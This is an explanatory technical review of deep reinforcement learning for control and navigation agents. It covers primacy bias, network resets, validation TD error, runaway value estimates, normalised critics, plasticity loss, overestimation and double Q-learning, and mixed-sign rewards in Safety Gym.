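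Varied training levels also have to be well chosen. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) compares ways of choosing training levels for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Agents trained on random levels solved none of the first nine puzzles in a human-designed set. Agents trained with ACCEL, a method that keeps and edits levels from which the agent still seems to have much to learn, solved those puzzles 30% to 100% of the time. Agents trained with another selection method solved almost none.

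Some tasks have no generator. A hospital, for example, has records of past patients but can't freely try out treatments on new ones. A team with only recorded data can train a model of the environment and let the agent practise inside it, as *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) does with a million recorded moves per game from 200 Procgen levels. The agent can then practise in as many imagined situations as the team has the computing power to generate, but the model that produces them has still learned from only 200 levels.

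## Control agents that train too hard on their earliest data

The game agents above overfitted because they saw too few levels. An agent that controls a robot may have only one task and one simulator, but it can still overfit to the experience it collected first. The risk is greatest when experience is hard to collect, as it is on a real robot, which moves slowly and wears out. Engineers then raise the update-to-data ratio, so that the agent trains several times on its replay buffer for every new step. A few extra updates per step can help, but many more can make the agent perform worse than it would with a single update, and researchers disagree about why.

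Most of the experiments use soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from a replay buffer. SAC adds an entropy bonus to the reward and trains two critics, using the lower of their predictions to offset the upward bias that comes from maximizing over estimated values. The standard version makes one update per step. The usual test tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that includes a fish, a hopping leg and a humanoid. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so returns range from 0 to 1,000.

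A buffer that keeps everything gives its oldest records the most use. At step s it holds s records, so a random sample of B records includes any particular one B/s times on average. With U updates per step, a record from step t gets used about

B · U · ln(T/t)

times by step T. If B is 256 and U is 1, a record from step 1,000 gets used about 1,770 times in a run of a million steps, and one from step 500,000 about 177 times. With 32 updates per step, the figures are about 57,000 and 5,700.

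### 100 transitions and 100,000 updates

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) used the name "primacy bias" for an agent's tendency to overfit its first experiences in a way that harms its later learning. In an extreme case, they had a SAC agent collect 100 transitions (records of single moves) in a task where a four-legged body has to run. The agent then made 100,000 updates on those transitions before going back to normal training. It had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

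No engineer would train an agent this way, but a milder version of the problem appeared at nine updates per step, where SAC also did badly on the same task. Nikishin and colleagues gave this failing agent's buffer to a fresh network with the same settings. The new agent's returns rose quickly and approached the best possible level. The data were therefore good enough to learn from, and the first agent failed because of what training had done to its network.

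### Resetting the network

Their remedy is to give some or all of the network's layers new random weights at regular intervals while keeping the buffer. They tested it on three agents. For SAC, they fully reset all the networks every 200,000 steps. For DrQ, which learns control from camera images, they reset the last three of seven layers. For SPR, which plays Atari games after only 100,000 steps of experience, they reset just the final layer. The table gives interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results to limit the effect of a few extreme runs.

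| Agent | Tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 10 control tasks | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | 19 control tasks from images | 569 | 762 |
| SPR | 26 Atari games (random play = 0, human = 1) | 0.380 | 0.478 |

Each figure comes from the best settings for that method. The best SAC agent without resets made one update per step, and the best one with resets made nine. The next table compares SAC agents that made the same number of updates.

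| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At one update per step, the agents did better without resets, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled the score. Resets are therefore mainly useful when data is reused heavily. Their effect also varied between tasks. With resets, SPR's score rose from about 8,900 to 60,200 in the Atari game Up N Down but fell from 2.1 to −9.0 in Pong.

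An agent recovers quickly after a reset because it still has its buffer. When Nikishin and colleagues emptied the buffer as well, the agent had to learn almost from scratch. Resetting the layers to their original starting weights worked about as well as resetting them to new random ones, so the first network's problem was not unlucky starting weights.

Performance still drops for a while after each reset, which could be dangerous on a real robot. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) avoids the drop by training two networks on a shared buffer. One network acts while the other only learns. At fixed intervals they switch roles, and the network that was acting is reset before it resumes learning. Across four tasks, each run with one and with four updates per step, this method had the best average performance during training in seven of the eight combinations. Its average was about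 12% higher than with ordinary resets.

### Replaying the same data to test the causes

A fresh network can succeed with a failing agent's buffer, but that result doesn't explain why the original network failed. In *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested several possible causes by controlling which data the agent saw.

The first possible explanation was poor data collection, in which an agent with a bad policy visits uninformative places and then has little to learn from. Li and colleagues logged all the data from one successful SAC run with resets, then trained new agents on this log, releasing the transitions gradually in their original order. Every new agent therefore learned from the same good data, regardless of its own actions. On a task where a fish swims to a target, performance still fell as the number of updates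 per step rose, so poor data collection alone can't explain the failure.

The mix of data in the log also changes over time because the agent that produced it was improving. To remove this change, Li and colleagues shuffled the log before gradually releasing it, so the amount of data still grew during training but the mix stayed the same. Extra updates did similar damage, so changing data can't be the only cause either. Even with shuffling, however, the critic's targets still change because the critic computes them from its own changing estimates.

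Another possible cause was the critic's estimates for actions that the data don't contain. Li and colleagues measured how much higher the critic valued the policy's actions than those in the data. This gap grew as performance fell in some tasks, but it hardly changed in the fish task, even though performance there got much worse.

### Validation temporal-difference error

Li and colleagues then held back some transitions and measured the critic's error on them. This validation temporal-difference error is the average, over the held-out transitions, of

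[ r + γ Q̄(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]²

where a′ is the action the policy would choose in the next state and Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. In the fish task, more updates per step generally lowered this error on the training data and raised it on the held-out data. The same pattern indicates overfitting in an image classifier.

To compare this measure with others, they trained agents with 1, 3, 9 and 20 updates per step and used each measure to pick one of the four. They then ranked the chosen agent by its actual return, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Picking at random would give an average rank of 2.5.

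| Measure used to pick the agent | Fish task | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the policy's actions and the logged ones | 2.28 | 1.82 |
| Bias of the estimates against actual returns | 2.22 | 1.70 |
| Temporal-difference error on training data | 2.44 | 1.70 |
| Temporal-difference error on held-out data | 1.36 | 1.61 |

Validation error was a far better indicator than the other measures in the fish task, but its lead across all seven tasks was only 0.09, with standard errors of about 0.05 on each figure. The evidence that it is the best general indicator is therefore weak. Li and colleagues treat it as a sign that training is failing rather than proof of overfitting.

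The measure also can't show whether the agent has missed a better route, because the held-out transitions come from the agent's own replay buffer. It compares the critic with a target that the critic helped to compute, so an agent that never finds a reward can predict 0 everywhere and have no error. An agent's error tends to rise as it improves and meets larger rewards, so using the measure to choose between agents with separate buffers could favour the one that has learned least.

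AVTD (automatic model selection using validation temporal-difference error) avoids the last problem by giving all its agents the same buffer. It trains several agents at once, each with a different regulariser (a method for discouraging overfitting). At each step, the agent with the lowest validation error usually chooses the action, and all the agents learn from the result. (The paper's pseudocode selects the agent with the highest error, apparently by mistake.) After every ten episodes, AVTD adds an episode to the held-out data.

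In 13 tasks, AVTD had an average rank of 3.15 among seven methods, against 3.60 for the best single regulariser. When Li and colleagues selected agents by training error instead in the fish task, they tended to get the agent with no regularisation, and performance suffered. AVTD can also fail. In a task with a two-link pendulum, for example, it settled on a poor regulariser. It also takes a lot of computation, since it trained five agents to get one.

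Critics show signs of overfitting in other kinds of training as well. *WCM* (2026) describes robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. With one training method, performance in unfamiliar conditions rose and then fell. Replacing the critic's output with a constant 0 improved results in unfamiliar conditions at a similar level of performance in familiar ones, which suggests the critic contributed to the decline.

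### Runaway value estimates

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) offer a rival explanation in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*. If an agent had only overfitted its early data, its critic should still predict the right values for those data. To test this, they repeated the extreme experiment on a simpler task, in which a robot finger spins an object, and looked at the critic's predictions.

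The agent collected 1,000 transitions and then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the discounted return cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The agent's estimates of this return began at a reasonable level but rose until they were far too high, even for the situations and actions in the buffer, which it had trained on most. More updates led to larger estimates and lower returns afterwards. Many of the agents eventually learned, but they first needed a lot of new data to unlearn the inflated values.

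Hussing and colleagues think the trouble starts with actions the agent has never tried. The critic's target depends on the action the policy would take next, which may not appear in the buffer. If the critic overestimates that action's value, the policy moves towards it and the target rises. Without new data, nothing corrects the error. Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights, may then speed up this growth because it bases each adjustment partly on running averages of past gradients.

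They tested the first part of this explanation by penalising the policy for straying from actions in the buffer. The estimates then grew much less but still became too large. The evidence about Adam is more preliminary. Adam's internal averages rose along with the estimates, but this doesn't show that the averages caused the rise.

The same thing happened in ordinary training. On a humanoid running task, the value estimates of SAC agents with 32 updates per step diverged at unpredictable times, including long after the early phase. The critic's error on its own training data also became very large, whereas an overfitted critic would have a small training error.

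Their remedy is a form of feature normalisation. The critic's earlier layers turn a state and action into a list of numbers, the feature vector φ, and the last layer multiplies these by weights w to get the value estimate. Hussing and colleagues divide the feature vector by its length first:

Q(s, a) = w · φ / ‖φ‖

The estimate can then never exceed the length of w, however large the numbers in the earlier layers become. If w has a length of 100, the estimate stays between −100 and 100. The last layer can still grow, so the limit isn't fixed, but the method was enough in the finger task. After 100,000 updates on the first 1,000 transitions, the estimates had the right scale and the agent began to learn immediately.

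On 15 control tasks, normalised agents with eight updates per step did about as well as ordinary agents with resets and 32 updates. Normalisation had a greater advantage in tasks with a simulated dog, which has a complicated body. Ordinary SAC with resets did no better than random behaviour there, but normalised SAC learned well with one update per step. Resets probably failed because the first network never learned to earn any reward, so its buffer held little useful data for training the next one.

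### How far the two explanations conflict

Either overfitting or diverging value estimates could explain much of the evidence. In both cases, a fresh network could learn from the failing agent's buffer, and resets would help. Nikishin and colleagues also defined primacy bias broadly, as any harmful overfitting to early experience. One of their examples is a critic whose value estimates became far too high in a standing task and didn't return to normal even after hundreds of thousands of steps.

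After extreme early training, Nikishin and colleagues saw no recovery in their agent, while Hussing and colleagues saw slow recovery. Both observations can be correct, because Nikishin and colleagues used 100 transitions in a four-legged running task and Hussing and colleagues used 1,000 in the easier finger task.

The fish task is harder for Hussing and colleagues to explain. The agents in Li and colleagues' analysis already normalised the features in the critic's last layer, which should have removed most of the damage if runaway estimates were the whole problem, but extra updates still harmed them. Overfitting doesn't explain the humanoid runs either, because the critic there failed to fit even its training data. Hussing and colleagues accept that runaway estimates are not the only cause. Resetting the policy network improved their normalised agents at 32 updates per step, and resetting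 the critic as well helped a little more.

Heavy updating probably causes both overfitting and divergence, in proportions that depend on the task. An engineer can get some idea of which problem a run has by logging the critic's error on both training and held-out data. A low training error with a rising held-out error suggests overfitting. If both errors grow rapidly along with the value estimates, the critic is diverging, and more varied data may come too late to help.

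### An early warning of divergence

Value estimates can start to grow long before a run fails. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (September 2026), Bu, Peng and colleagues tested whether this growth is a useful warning. They did 612 training runs across five simulated locomotion tasks, with 2 to 16 updates per step. An automatic guard stopped any run in which the critic's error exceeded 10⁸ or its average estimate exceeded 10⁶ in magnitude.

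The experiment was a stress test. Its networks had 2,048 units in each hidden layer, eight times the standard width, and no normalisation, so that divergence would be common enough to study. On the two-legged walking task Walker2d, at 16 updates per step, the guard stopped all ten runs with the wide networks but none of the 24 runs with standard networks and smaller batches. The results therefore apply mainly to engineers who enlarge a critic without normalising it.

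The warning signal is how fast the average size of the critic's estimates grows, on a logarithmic scale, between steps 5,000 and 15,000. Bu and colleagues used concordance to check whether runs with faster early growth diverged sooner. Concordance is the share of pairs of runs, among those that can be put in order, in which the guard stopped the faster-growing run first. Guessing would score 0.5.

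At four updates per step, concordance was 0.78 in Walker2d and 0.98 in Ant, a task with a four-legged body. The guard stopped 31 of 64 Walker2d runs and 11 of 32 Ant runs within 80,000 steps. In a typical run that the guard later stopped, the estimates at step 15,000 still had to grow more than a hundredfold to trigger it. The size of the estimates at that step was about as informative as their growth rate, so an engineer could use the size alone.

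The share of dormant (almost inactive) units in the network did not usefully predict which runs the guard would stop. It scored 0.38 in Walker2d and 0.37 in Ant, where guessing scores 0.5. In HalfCheetah, a task with a two-legged running body, more than three quarters of the critic's units were dormant at 16 updates per step. Returns still rose up to 60,000 steps, and the estimates stayed around 100. But in one such run that continued to 200,000 steps, the estimates passed 1,000 and the return fell to less than half its best level, without triggering the guard.

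A rule that stopped fast-growing Walker2d runs at step 15,000 caught 22 of the 31 that would have diverged, but also stopped six that would have finished. It saved 9.9% of the computing time. The signal had no predictive value for TD3, another actor-critic method. The near-perfect result in Ant is less useful than it looks, because none of those agents ever achieved a positive return.

Bu and colleagues also tested LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's signals for each input to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They ran 32 pairs of Walker2d agents that differed only in whether the critic used LayerNorm. The guard stopped 17 of the 32 runs without LayerNorm and none of the runs with it. However, in the 15 pairs where both runs finished, the median return was 84.8 with LayerNorm and 251.7 without it.

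That comparison favours the ordinary critic because it leaves out every pair where the ordinary critic diverged. The runs were also short, and many ordinary critics that reached the end may have been close to failing. In the earlier set of 64 Walker2d runs, the estimates were still climbing in 30 of the 33 runs that the guard didn't stop. Even so, LayerNorm clearly slowed early learning in this set-up, and preventing divergence didn't by itself produce a good agent.

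### Loss of plasticity

Researchers often describe all these failures as a loss of plasticity. Maheshwari and colleagues define a network as having lost plasticity if further training improves it less effectively than it would a freshly initialised network. Nikishin and colleagues' experiment with the failing agent's buffer is close to a direct test of this, because the old network and the fresh one had the same data available and only the fresh one learned well.

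Control agents are prone to the problem because their learning task keeps changing. The agent meets new situations as its policy improves, and the critic's targets change as the critic improves. A network that has adapted closely to the old task may adapt badly to the new one. Dormant units, large weights and less varied features often accompany this loss of adaptability, but Maheshwari and colleagues note that none of them explains it consistently and that the underlying cause is still unknown. The HalfCheetah runs show why an engineer shouldn't rely on dormant units alone to detect it.

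Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measured plasticity more directly in an October 2026 study of noisy environments. At intervals during training, they gave the critic a small test task: to reproduce its current outputs with a random offset added to each one. Plasticity is the share of the initial error that the critic can remove in a fixed number of updates:

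plasticity = (error before − error after) / error before

If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8. The test adds the offsets to the critic's own outputs, so it starts with about the same error at any stage of training, which makes the results comparable.

Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC agents on three tasks, adding random noise to the agents' observations or actions. They compared ordinary SAC with versions that used resets, LayerNorm or both. Noise might make early overfitting more harmful, because an agent that relies too heavily on a few early samples can't average out the noise in them. If so, resets should help more as the noise increases.

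When the observations were noisy, the advantage of resets grew with the noise, and resets alone did better than resets combined with LayerNorm at all three noise levels. When the actions were noisy, the advantage didn't grow, and the combination did better than resets alone. Each setting had only five runs, and in the walking humanoid task all four versions performed about equally badly at the highest level of observation noise.

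In the four-legged running task, most agents that failed to improve on random behaviour had also lost nearly all their plasticity. In an easier task, noise left the critics more plastic on average, perhaps because it stopped them from settling too early on a simple behaviour. These are correlations, and runaway value estimates may cause both plasticity loss and poor returns. In the four-legged task with the strongest observation noise, ordinary SAC's estimates did run away, and training never recovered. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that in noisy environments, keeping value estimates stable matters more than preventing overfitting to early samples, which tends to reduce performance only gradually.

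### Comparing the remedies

Nikishin and colleagues compared resets with two standard ways to reduce overfitting. The figures are interquartile means on the same control tasks as before.

| Method | SAC | DrQ |
|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 501 | 569 |
| Resets | 656 | 762 |
| L2 penalty on the weights | 412 | 463 |
| Dropout | 219 | 492 |

In this test, the L2 penalty and dropout made both agents worse. No strength of L2 penalty helped the agent that had made 100,000 updates on 100 transitions recover. But Li and colleagues found that weight decay, which is similar to the L2 penalty and shrinks the weights a little at every update, was one of the best methods on the same family of tasks.

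Differences in set-up may account for this. Nikishin and colleagues penalised both the policy and the critic, while Li and colleagues applied weight decay only to the critic. With Adam, an L2 penalty and weight decay also have different effects, because Adam rescales the penalty along with the rest of the gradient. For dropout, Nikishin and colleagues switched off 10% or 50% of units. Li and colleagues switched off only 1% or 3% and added LayerNorm, a combination that worked well on some tasks. The low scores in the table are therefore evidence against the settings that produced them more than against the methods in general.

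Normalisation acts throughout training and causes no sudden drops in performance. It is most useful when value estimates are diverging. Resets can repair a wider range of problems, since they discard whatever has gone wrong in the network, but they depend on a buffer that contains useful experience. The buffer doesn't have to hold every past transition. DrQ kept only its latest 100,000 to save memory and still benefited from resets.

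Better value estimates don't always lead to better behaviour. In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025), SAC agents with unusually small policy networks had critics that underestimated reward. Normalisation, weight decay and critic resets reduced the underestimation in many cases but hardly improved the agents' returns.

### Larger critics with normalisation built in

More recent designs combine several of these methods so that they can use a larger critic. Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024) present BRO in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*. BRO is a version of SAC whose critic has about 5 million weights, roughly seven times the usual number. It uses LayerNorm, weight decay and full resets, and makes ten updates per step. They developed it by training more than 15,000 agents.

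The dog tasks show what the critic's design contributes. Nauman and colleagues kept the rest of BRO the same and tried three kinds of critic:

| Critic | Average value estimate | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 120,000 | 167 |
| Spectral normalisation | 154 | 74 |
| BRO's critic | 58 | 764 |

Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can amplify its input. It kept the critic's estimates hundreds of times smaller than in the plain network, but the agent earned even less because the critic still couldn't fit its targets. BRO's critic had moderate estimates and a small error. When Nauman and colleagues put it into standard SAC without BRO's other changes, performance was weak, consistent with the poor returns Bu and colleagues saw when they added only LayerNorm.

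Enlarging the critic was also a better use of computing time than adding updates. An agent with a 26-million-weight critic and one update per step clearly outperformed one with a small critic and 15 updates per step, and took a third of the time to train. Resets mattered less as the critic grew, and the largest version without resets nearly matched BRO with resets.

*SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) changes the network but not the learning algorithm. It rescales each input using that input's average and spread so far, and applies LayerNorm inside the network and before the output. It also uses residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Lee and colleagues argue that this design biases the network toward simple functions, so extra capacity is less likely to cause overfitting.

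Lee and colleagues tested this on three humanoid tasks with networks of 100,000 to 17 million weights. SAC performed worse as an ordinary network grew, but better as SimBa grew. On the hardest tasks, adding residual connections to an ordinary network raised the average return by 50 points, adding LayerNorm raised it by 150, and combining all the parts raised it by 550. Across 51 tasks, SAC with SimBa matched or beat the leading methods of the time without a high update-to-data ratio. The networks that favoured simple functions most before training also performed best after it. This fits their explanation, but the same changes also keep signals at a stable scale, which could help for other reasons.

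Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *R2R2* that a successor, SimbaV2, was the strongest existing design for these tasks. They improved on it by adding a part that learns to predict how the agent's internal description of the world will change after each action. They also penalised features that duplicate one another, to make heavy data reuse less likely to fill the description with redundant information. At 20 updates per step, this penalty improved another agent, TD7, by about 22%, and it further improved the extended SimbaV2. Normalised critics have therefore not removed all the overfitting caused by heavy reuse, and some of what remains seems to be in the features the critic uses.

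Engineers still have to choose the number of updates. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reviews work by Rybkin and colleagues, which found that the best trade-off between data and computing time follows regular patterns, so engineers can estimate it from small runs before starting a large one. *Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (2026), a large comparison of design choices, found that adapting the number of critic updates during training was more reliable than fixing it in advance.

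## Navigation robots rewarded for progress and penalised for collisions

Most of the control tasks above rewarded the agent for one thing, such as running or standing. A robot that has to cross a cluttered room needs a reward with at least two terms, a positive one for progress towards the goal and a negative one for hitting things. Researchers call this a mixed-sign reward. The value of a route is then its rewards for progress minus its penalties for collisions, and a small error in either can change the result greatly.

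Suppose a route will earn 12 points for progress and lose 10 through collisions, so its true value is 2. The critic will value the route at 0 if it overestimates the collision penalty by 20%, and at 4, twice the true value, if it underestimates the penalty by 20%. If both terms were positive, a 20% error in the 10-point term would change the total by only 9%.

Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins (2023), in *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that errors like these cause standard methods to do badly on such tasks. They build on earlier work about how value errors arise and spread.

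### How an overestimate spreads

The optimizer's curse can occur with only two actions. Suppose a robot at a junction can go left or right, and both actions have a true value of 10. The critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, and the two errors are independent. The estimates are therefore equally likely to be 11 and 11, 11 and 9, 9 and 11, or 9 and 9. The higher estimate is 11 in three cases and 9 in the fourth, so it averages 10.5, which is 0.5 above the true value.

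Q-learning puts this number into the target for the move that led to the junction. If that move earns no reward and γ is 0.99, the target averages about 10.4, although the true value is 9.9. If the robot could instead take a route worth 10.1, it will still tend to choose the junction, which is worse, and the inflated value will enter the targets for even earlier moves.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, point out that overestimates do harm when they are uneven, because bootstrapping then spreads false information about which states are better. If all the estimates were too high by the same amount, the robot would still choose correctly. They also prove that errors can cause overestimation without being random. If m actions are equally good and their estimates are correct on average but not individually, the highest estimate is too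 high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where C is the average squared error. In Atari games, they found that DQN, the standard deep version of Q-learning, often predicted much more reward than it earned. In two games with extreme overestimates, its scores fell when the overestimation began.

A robot with continuous motor commands can't list every action and pick the best. Actor-critic methods such as TD3 instead adjust the policy in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, show that this also produces overestimates. They compare two small updates to the same policy, one that follows the learned critic and an ideal one that follows the true values. If the critic doesn't underestimate the ideal policy on average, then

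critic's estimate for the learned policy
≥ critic's estimate for the ideal policy
≥ true value of the ideal policy
≥ true value of the learned policy

The first inequality holds because the learned policy moved in the direction the critic rates best, and the last holds because the ideal policy moved in the direction that is really best. The critic therefore overestimates the value of the policy the robot uses. This can start the feedback loop that Hussing and colleagues suspect causes runaway value estimates.

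Fujimoto and colleagues compared the critic's predictions with the returns from 1,000 episodes and found that it clearly overestimated them in two simulated locomotion tasks. Meng, Gorbet and Kulić (2020), in *The Effect of Multi-step Methods on Overestimation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that poor runs of DDPG, the method that TD3 improves on, always coincided with extremely large value estimates. They reduced the overestimation by adding up several real rewards before using the critic's estimate, but the estimates still rose sharply at the start of training in every version they tried.

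### Double Q-learning and the clipped version

Taking the maximum combines two steps, selecting an action and evaluating it. Ordinary Q-learning uses the same estimates for both, so an error that gets an action selected also inflates its value. Double Q-learning trains two sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, on different experiences. To update Q₁, it computes

a* = the action with the highest Q₁(s′, a′)
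target = r + γ Q₂(s′, a*)

and it swaps the roles to update Q₂. At the junction, Q₂ is equally likely to be 11 or 9 for whichever way Q₁ selects, so the evaluation averages 10 and the bias disappears. If one way were truly better, Q₁ would sometimes select the other, and the average would then fall below the value of the best action.

The correction works only to the extent that the two sets of errors are independent. Double DQN, which van Hasselt and colleagues built for deep networks, evaluates actions with an older copy of the same network. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) found that it still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. The paper's own method trains two sets of estimates that share most of one network. It overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 games and performed better in 47. Using two entirely separate networks lowered the estimates further,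 often until they were too low, but scored worse than sharing layers, so less overestimation doesn't guarantee a better policy.

In actor-critic methods, the policy changes so slowly that an older copy of the critic makes nearly the same errors as the current one. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore train two critics, but these also share a replay buffer and so are not fully independent. Sometimes the second critic gives an even higher value to an action that the first already overrates. Clipped double Q-learning guards against this by using the lower prediction:

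target = r + γ min( Q₁(s′, a*), Q₂(s′, a*) )

Here a* is the action the policy chooses. The target is never higher than it would be with Q₁ alone, but it can be too low. At the junction, Q₁ is 11 for the chosen way with probability 3/4, and Q₂ is 11 with probability 1/2. Both are 11 with probability 3/8, and otherwise the lower one is 9, so the average is 9.75. If the policy's choice did not depend on either critic's errors, the average would be 9.5.

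Fujimoto and colleagues accept some underestimation because the policy avoids actions whose values are too low, so those errors don't spread. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites several experiments in which the clipped method underestimated values. Underestimation may matter more for a robot with collision penalties, since a robot that avoids every underrated route may hardly move.

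### SAC and TD3 in Safety Gym

Markowitz and colleagues tested navigation robots in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks. The Point robot moves and turns on a flat surface, the Car has two independently driven wheels, and the Doggo has four legs and 12 controls. Each robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of places, completing as many as it can in 1,000 steps. The positions of the goals and obstacles are random. The robot earns rewards for progress and for completing the task, and loses a fixed amount of reward whenever it touches an obstacle.

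Their explanation extends the primacy bias described earlier. An agent that overfits its first experiences will favour whichever reward term is easiest to improve early in training. For example, it can reduce collisions by moving less, long before it can reliably find a goal. Its buffer then contains few successes, so the critic has few examples from which to learn that moving leads to reward. When a reward combines positive and negative terms, an agent that favours one term can ignore the other that was meant to balance it, and this may persist for the rest of training.

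To look for this pattern, they trained each algorithm on 24 configurations of robot, obstacles, task and penalty, with five runs of each. They divided the change in average collision cost over the first 200,000 steps by the change in average positive reward, then compared this early ratio with the agent's total reward at the end of training.

SAC and TD3 usually earned high positive rewards only when the penalty was almost negligible. With larger penalties, they tended to give collisions more weight than did OPAC², the method Markowitz and colleagues propose. SAC and TD3 matched OPAC²'s final reward only in configurations where their early ratios were similar to OPAC²'s.

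OPAC² also learns from a replay buffer, but it doesn't push the policy towards the critic's highest estimates. It samples an action and changes the network's weights in the direction

∇ log π(a | s) · [ Q(s, a) − V(s) ]

where the estimated value of the state, V(s), serves as the baseline. SAC and TD3 instead follow the slope of the critic's estimate, which can lead the policy to actions that the critic wrongly overrates. Markowitz and colleagues call OPAC²'s updates "gentler" and find that it needs only one Q-network.

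With fixed penalties, SAC and TD3 generally performed poorly without resets, especially when the penalty was large. Resetting their networks every 200,000 steps helped, and in many cases let them learn where they otherwise failed, but both still often performed worse than OPAC². Resets usually made OPAC² worse. OPAC² typically performed about as well as PPO and a similar method, TRPO, while using 20 to 50 times less experience.

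SAC and TD3 had larger temporal-difference errors on held-out data than OPAC², and resets reduced them, which is consistent with overfitting. But in every Car and Point task, their critics underestimated the return, so the agents were too pessimistic about their own performance rather than overconfident. Clipping could be the cause, since it uses the lower of two critics' predictions, which will often come from the critic that predicts more collisions. Markowitz and colleagues did not remove the clipping to test this.

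### What the experiments leave open

Early adjustment was associated with final reward, but Markowitz and colleagues measured the early ratio without controlling it, so a difficult obstacle course could have caused both slow early progress and a poor final score. To show that an agent's early priorities caused the later failure, they would need to change those priorities while keeping everything else the same.

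The comparison of methods is more direct, but OPAC² differs from SAC and TD3 in its policy update, its use of one Q-network instead of two, its rescaled advantages (the bracket in the formula above), its activation functions and its form of entropy bonus. Markowitz and colleagues tried the same activation functions in SAC and TD3 and saw little difference, so these probably aren't the explanation. The effects of the other changes are harder to separate.

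The fixed-penalty experiments also don't directly test the claim that errors distort the progress and collision terms unequally. The critics in those experiments predicted only the combined return, so their errors can't be separated into the part from each term.

The role of the negative sign is also uncertain. On ten DeepMind Control Suite tasks without mixed-sign rewards, OPAC² performed worse than SAC overall and about as well as TD3 or slightly better. This supports the idea that OPAC²'s advantage comes from handling competing terms, but these tasks differ from those in Safety Gym in many other ways. A closer test would add the same constant to the reward at every step in Safety Gym. Since every episode lasts 1,000 steps, a large enough constant would make all the rewards positive without changing which policy is best. If SAC and TD3 still failed, the conflict between the terms would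 be a more likely cause than their signs.

### A separate critic for each term

Engineers can keep the terms apart by training one critic to predict the positive reward and another to predict the collision cost. The policy then uses

Q(s, a) = Q_reward(s, a) − β Q_cost(s, a)

where β is the penalty per unit of cost. If both critics predict correctly for the same policy, this equals the value under the combined reward. Engineers can also check each critic's error separately, and changing β doesn't require the critics to relearn what happens under the current policy.

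*Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) extends this idea to a walking robot with an arm, using separate critics for walking, arm movement and the timing of foot contacts. The foot-contact rewards get their own critic because they arrive less often. The method rescales each critic's advantages before adding them, so that a group with numerically large rewards doesn't dominate the others. But rescaling may also give a trivial term as much influence as an important one.

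*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) uses one network with a separate output for each reward term, and resolves conflicts between the policy updates. Suppose the update for avoiding collisions points in the direction (1, 0) and the update for progress is (−1, 2). The −1 counteracts the collision update. If avoiding collisions has priority, the method removes this conflicting part, which changes the progress update to (0, 2).

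*Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation via Centralized Training* (2026) describes a critic with separate outputs for the task and the grasp, and says that splitting the critic this way is most useful when value estimation is the bottleneck. Each reward term should also depend on a small set of variables that the other terms mostly don't use. A navigation robot only partly meets this condition, because its position and speed affect both progress and collisions.

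In a second set of experiments, Markowitz and colleagues gave every agent separate reward and cost critics and a limit on collision costs, and still found differences between the methods. All the methods reached the limit, but OPAC² earned the highest positive rewards in every environment. Resets again helped SAC and TD3, though not always enough to match OPAC².

### When the terms don't simply add up

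With fixed weights, the agent can safely combine the average values of the reward terms. Combining averages can fail if the designer's preferences are non-linear, for example if a few collisions are acceptable but more than a set number are not. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) calls one such failure value function interference.

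In their example, each outcome has three scores, and its usefulness is twice the first score minus the product of the other two. One action gives (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability. Both outcomes have a usefulness of 14 − 5 = 9. Another action always gives (8, −3, −3), with a usefulness of 16 − 9 = 7. A designer who cares about each outcome should prefer the first action. But Q-learning stores the first action's average scores, (7, −3, −3), which have a usefulness of 5, so the agent chooses the second.

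Vamplew and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of learning rate and exploration level. At learning rates of 0.7 or below, all but one trial ended with the wrong choice. More training doesn't solve this, because the averages the agent has learned are correct but don't contain the information it needs.

Interference can occur even when the environment has no randomness. If two later actions are equally good but have different scores, an agent that alternates between them will learn an average that matches neither score. Always choosing the same action in a tie lowered the share of trials that ended with a wrong policy by almost 30 percentage points. Some errors remained, partly because the agent's preferred action kept changing while it learned.

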